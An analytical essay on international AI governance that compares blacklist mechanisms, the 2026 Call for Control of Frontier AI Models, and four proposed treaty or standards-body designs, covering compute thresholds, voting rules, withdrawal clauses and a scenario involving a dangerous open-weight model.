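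Each of these groups would need an incentive similar to the banks' fear of fines. Members could fine a cloud provider that hosted a model after the testing body had reported a serious fault in it, or make the provider pay for part of any damage the model caused. Insurers might then charge more to cover companies that used the model. Without penalties or liability, the testing body would have to rely on reputational pressure alone, which may not outweigh a large contract. If members did impose them, the body would have to watch for providers refusing too many customers, as banks do. When the fine for hosting one dangerous model is much larger than the income from a small customer, a cloud provider may drop every customer in the listed country, including a hospital that uses a harmless model to read X-rays.

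An AI body should list models or developers rather than whole countries where it can. FATF lists countries because it judges how governments supervise their banks, but a testing body can examine a particular model. Kenya, which belongs to the Network, is on FATF's grey list. If an AI list worked the same way, one reckless developer in Nairobi could make computing power harder to get for every Kenyan company.

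The Montreal exemption would suit AI models well. A developer from a country outside the agreement could submit its model to the same tests as members' developers and, if it passed, sell on the same terms. The testing body would have to offer the tests at a price small developers could afford. Paragraph 9 also offers a way to extend the rules. If members added autonomous agents to a treaty that covered only chatbots, a state that rejected the addition would be treated as a non-member for agents but remain a member for chatbots.

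Pressure of this kind would still depend on a few governments. FATF's lists are effective largely because so many international payments need dollars and the United States supports the lists. American companies supply much of the world's cloud computing and most of the best AI chips, so a list that the US government opposed would have little effect, and one that named American developers would probably have none. China has its own cloud providers and makes some of its own chips. Countries whose developers rent computers abroad would be the most exposed, but few of the most capable models come from them. Open-weight models weaken the method further, because people can run downloaded copies on their own hardware.

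## Treaty designs for an international AI agency

A treaty could give an AI body its own members, money and powers, whereas blacklists and trade bans depend on a few governments that already control a market. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for AI. By then researchers had published three detailed designs for one, and the head of Google DeepMind had proposed an American alternative.

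### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It covers the most capable models at any given time and makes three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

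The third request is modest. The signatories did not commit to a treaty by agreeing to "explore" the idea, and "enable verification" leaves open whether the institution would have its own inspectors. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but the signatories did not ask for it to be able to restrict the model. They also addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a legislature can make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

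The organisers left the institution's form open. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar agency within the UN, but he did not insist on it because some governments distrust the UN (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for technological stability, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

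The Finnish list had 22 names on 21 September. Two were Finnish, the president and the prime minister, so the list represented 20 countries and the Commission. This is probably why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

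Five of the Network's ten members come from governments or institutions on that list: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. France, Japan and Britain signed the Paris Declaration in November instead, and Canada signed both. By the end of the year, every member except South Korea and the United States had therefore backed some form of joint testing or oversight. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France may not have signed in September because it wanted to lead its own initiative. Britain preferred to work on standards through the G20, a forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027.

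### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. Kratsios accepted international dialogue but said American legislators would regulate for Americans and other countries should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

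Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of the two best-known American developers were at the UN that week to ask for the opposite. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the Security Council start with narrow agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted a system for states to verify each other's commitments. But a company cannot join a treaty on its government's behalf.

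China's position is less clear. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI. Neither statement is an offer to admit inspectors, and China did not sign the Call. It has been more willing to deal directly with Washington. The day before the Call, senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

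The Paris Declaration of 9 November brought in more governments but did not create an agency. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). One advantage of the G20 for Britain's plan is that both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either could block a proposal.

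### Four designs

Robert Trager and eleven colleagues published the first design, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, in August 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would get a certificate if its own rules and enforcement met an international standard, and members would restrict trade with countries without one. They based the design partly on the Financial Action Task Force.

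In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would examine companies and data centres as well as national rules. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also help members use the technology. A separate agreement would let only countries with a certified regulatory system import the most advanced AI chips.

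The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted treaty articles for a coalition that would stop such systems from being built, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

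Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the fourth design in July 2026, a month after the shutdown of Fable 5. His standards body would not need a treaty. American developers would pay for it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. The news site TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day or so.

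| Clause | Certification (Trager) | Agency (Belfield) | Coalition (Scher and colleagues) | US standards body (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | National regulation of civilian AI | Training runs above about 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, large groups of chips, some research | Frontier models from any country |
| Access | Review of a country's rules | Remote monitoring, later audits of data centres | Inspectors at monitored data centres | Up to 30 days before release |
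| Restrictive measures | Members limit trade | National regulators act | Treaty bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory |
| Non-members | Lose trade in AI products and perhaps chips | Lose imports of advanced chips | Lose AI chips, may face sanctions or disruption | Must pass to sell in the United States |
| Changing the rules | New standards for certificates | Step by step, as national rules converge | United States and China must both agree | Voluntary tests become compulsory |

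### Why thresholds drift

Belfield and Scher's team both define their scope mainly by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. But a fixed number loses its meaning as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a certain ability needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

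$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years, because a threefold reduction each year compounds to a factor of 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81. It would be just as dangerous but fall far below Belfield's threshold.

Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a handful of very large projects. Scher and colleagues want to limit what models can do, which would require the threshold to fall. Negotiators would need to decide between these goals before they choose a number. Scher and colleagues would also ban some research into better training methods to slow the progress that forces the threshold down, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

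The draft treaty allows anyone to run up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the point at which a training run needs approval, and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the point at which it is banned outright. Someone could therefore hide a small illegal training run on unmonitored chips, but would struggle to hide a large one.

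In Trager's design, the organization would judge how a country regulates, so the design does not centre on such a number. This makes it easier to cover new types of system by updating the standard, but the organization would discover a bad model only if the national regulator did.

### Who gets in, and who can say no

Belfield wants to begin with light monitoring. An auditor could, for instance, send a coded request to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing else about the work. Visits to data centres would come after trials. Scher's team does not think remote methods are ready, so its inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips. The US and Chinese governments would also gather their own intelligence.

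Critics of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one object that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training is tangible because it requires huge data centres, vast amounts of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of nuclear equipment under export controls. This is a good reply about training, but it does not cover a finished model that anyone can download.

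Only the coalition's treaty would itself prohibit anything. It would also make enforcement easier by presuming that unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent, but a company that miscounted its operations would start out under suspicion. In the other two international designs, the body reports and governments decide. Under Hassabis's plan, an American rule would eventually keep a failing model off the US market.

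Countries outside the coalition would fare worst. Its members would deny them AI chips and could impose sanctions, which international law mostly allows. But Scher and colleagues also mention other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" dangerous development. If that meant sabotaging a data centre in a country outside the treaty, the members' agreement would not make it lawful. The sabotage could be lawful only with that country's consent, in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, and fear of a future superintelligence would be a very weak ground for self-defence.

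Hassabis wants his proposed body to test all frontier models but does not explain how it would compel Chinese developers to take part. TechCentral adds that African governments would have no voice on its board, although its tests could determine which models reach their markets. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

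### The Frankenstein problem

In a 2013 article, the law professor Andrew Guzman compared states that create an international organization to Dr Frankenstein. They give it staff, expertise and some independence, and it may later act against their wishes. States protect themselves by giving it little authority and keeping control of its decisions. Guzman argued that they have overdone this, leaving their organizations too weak to do much harm but also too weak to solve many of the problems states share.

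One could answer Guzman that the fear is reasonable, since WHO's staff issued travel warnings in 2003 before any rule mentioned them, and the OPCW gained the power to assign blame over Russia's objections. But most members approved of both changes, so Canada and Syria, the states that suffered from them, lost control to other members at least as much as to staff. Voting rules address a government's fear of being outvoted, while budgets, time limits and outside review address its fear of an ambitious Director-General.

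Tana Johnson's 2014 book *Organizational Progeny* questions whether states are fully in charge even at the start. She found that the staff of existing organizations often help design new ones and tend to make them harder for states to control. If so, governments may have weakened their organizations less than Guzman supposed. The Network's institutes could similarly influence the design of an AI agency, because they know more about testing than the diplomats who would negotiate the treaty.

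Guzman's account fits the American position poorly. Trump and Kratsios rejected any global regulator, however carefully governments confined it. They did not complain that an agency's staff might exceed their powers. Tighter controls on the staff might reassure a hesitant government such as Japan's, but they would not address Kratsios's objection.

The four designs distribute control very differently. Trager's organization would have little power of its own, so states would risk little by creating it. Scher's coalition would have a great deal of power, but the United States and China would form its first Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Those two states would therefore have no reason to fear losing control of it. Every other member would have accepted strict limits on its own AI industry without a seat on the Council, unless the two founders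 chose to enlarge it.

### Rules that can change without a new treaty

Negotiators can fix a threshold in the treaty itself or put it in an annex that members can change more easily. The Montreal Protocol does both. Members must amend the protocol to add a chemical, but a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on one it already covers, as long as the vote includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, even those that voted against them.

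The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes. In 2019 its members used it to add nerve agents of the type used in Salisbury to the list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect the following year without new ratifications. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold in the same way.

Adjustable rules weaken democratic control. A parliament might ratify a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations when it affects five companies, and treaty members could later vote to lower it so that it affects five hundred. The treaty could require new ratification for any change larger than a factor of ten. It should also state the threshold's purpose, so that members can tell whether a change serves it.

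An optional protocol, like the nuclear Additional Protocol, lets willing states accept further obligations without holding up the rest, but the states that other members worry about most may not sign. For AI, this is especially a problem if the protocol covers access, because a dangerous project could move to a member that had refused inspections. It would do less damage if some states stayed out of a protocol on sharing incident reports.

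### Seven votes out of ten

Suppose an AI treaty has ten members, and one of them hosts most of the leading developers. If extending the body's powers requires unanimity, that member can stop any extension alone. If it requires two-thirds, the calculation is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times 10\approx 6.7$$

so seven votes are enough. The host would need three allies to block a proposal. If only votes cast count, as at the OPCW, the number can be smaller still. With four members abstaining, four votes against two would carry the proposal, even though six of the ten had not supported it.

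Without the host, the seven could test open-weight models, publish the results, share incident reports and set common conditions for their own markets. But they could not examine an unreleased model on a server in the host's territory unless the host made the developer cooperate. If the treaty made their vote binding, the host could refuse only by breaching the treaty or leaving it. If it left, it might also end all the voluntary cooperation the others had received before the vote.

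An AI treaty could give more weight to countries with more computing power, much as shipping law gives more weight to countries with larger merchant fleets. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, a technical change normally takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The drawback of counting computing power instead of ships is that a country hosting more than half of the world's computing power would have a veto.

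A treaty could also set different approval rules for different activities. Members could approve tests and publications by a two-thirds vote if these didn't require the host state's cooperation, while access to closed models would require the host's agreement, either in the treaty or case by case. The host would then have less reason to leave the treaty over a test it disliked. It could still protect a reckless developer from inspection, but other members could respond by barring that developer's products from their markets.

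### Expiry, review and withdrawal

An emergency power is easier to accept if it ends automatically. WHO's Director-General can extend emergency recommendations when they expire, but extending a restriction on an AI model should probably require a new vote by members, because some parties benefit when an emergency continues, such as competitors of the developer whose model is off the market. However, if the time limit is short and members fail to agree on an extension, the model could return to the market before anyone has repaired it.

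Independent review protects the developer and also protects the agency from national courts. In 2001 a Security Council committee placed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure as it applied to him, although it could not overturn the Security Council's decision. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member takes the case to the Council itself.

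An AI agency that listed dangerous models could expect similar lawsuits if developers had nowhere else to appeal. A small panel of judges and technical experts could hear urgent cases within days and decide whether the evidence supported the restriction. Governments may dislike showing the panel secret intelligence, so the treaty would have to provide for members with security clearance. Without a panel, a court in one member state could cancel the restriction there, and customers everywhere would then move their work to that country.

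Most governments will insist on a right to withdraw. North Korea took advantage of the NPT's short notice period when inspectors asked for access, so an AI treaty could require a year's notice and let inspections continue on any chips the state had bought as a member. The state would still keep its models, its engineers and whatever it learned from joint tests. But if leaving were almost impossible, cautious states would not join or would agree only to weak duties, so a treaty with strong inspections may need a generous exit clause.

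### One dangerous model in three countries

Suppose a Brazilian developer publishes the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks. Copies run on servers in Canada, and a Swiss company sells access to the model online. Canada is a member of each international arrangement, while Brazil and Switzerland are members of none.

Anyone can download the model, so anyone may test it, including all the bodies discussed here. Governments also start with the same powers under every arrangement. Canada can order data centres on its territory to stop running the model if Canadian law allows it, Switzerland can act against the Swiss seller, and Brazil can act against the developer. The arrangements determine whether anyone can require Canada to act, and how much pressure members can put on Switzerland and Brazil.

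Today's Network could test the model jointly and, if the participating institutes agreed, publish a warning, but it has no authority to do more. Canada would decide for itself what to do about the servers. The EU's AI Office could act if the developer or the Swiss company had placed the model on the EU market, but it would be using its powers under EU law, and its decision would apply only within the EU.

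The organization Trager proposes would assess a country's rules, such as Canada's, rather than individual AI models. Canada might lose its certificate if it had no law for removing dangerous models from its data centres, so it would have a strong reason to pass such a law. If Brazil and Switzerland had no certificates, members could restrict AI products from both countries. Those restrictions would hurt a Brazilian manufacturer that uses harmless software, but they might not cover free downloads, because trade rules usually apply to goods and services that are sold.

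Belfield's agency could audit the Canadian data centres, but mainly for undeclared training runs, and these servers are running a finished model. Unless the agency's standards also covered the use of models, it could only pass its test results to the Canadian regulator. Members could stop selling advanced chips to Brazil and Switzerland. That would make the developer's next model harder to train, but nobody needs new chips to keep using this one.

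Scher's coalition has the strongest powers, but they would still leave gaps. It could inspect large Canadian data centres, and Canada would have a treaty duty to admit the inspectors. But anyone may run up to 16 chips without monitoring, and those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a full copy would fit. The drafters accept that their agreement mainly aims to prevent training, and that controlling the use of a dangerous model would require more invasive measures. The coalition could sanction Brazil but could not lawfully send inspectors there without Brazil's consent.

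Under Hassabis's plan, once the tests were compulsory, the model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. American regulators could then stop the Swiss company from selling to American customers. They have no general authority over servers in Canada, but American cloud companies own many of them, and a state may regulate its own companies abroad. The US government could therefore order those companies to remove the model even if Canada objected, but a Canadian-owned data centre could continue to host it.

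No arrangement could recall the copies already on private computers. The most useful response to those copies would be to tell hospitals quickly which flaws the model exploits. To do this, a body needs a working test and a way to reach the hospitals, but it does not need the power to restrict anyone.
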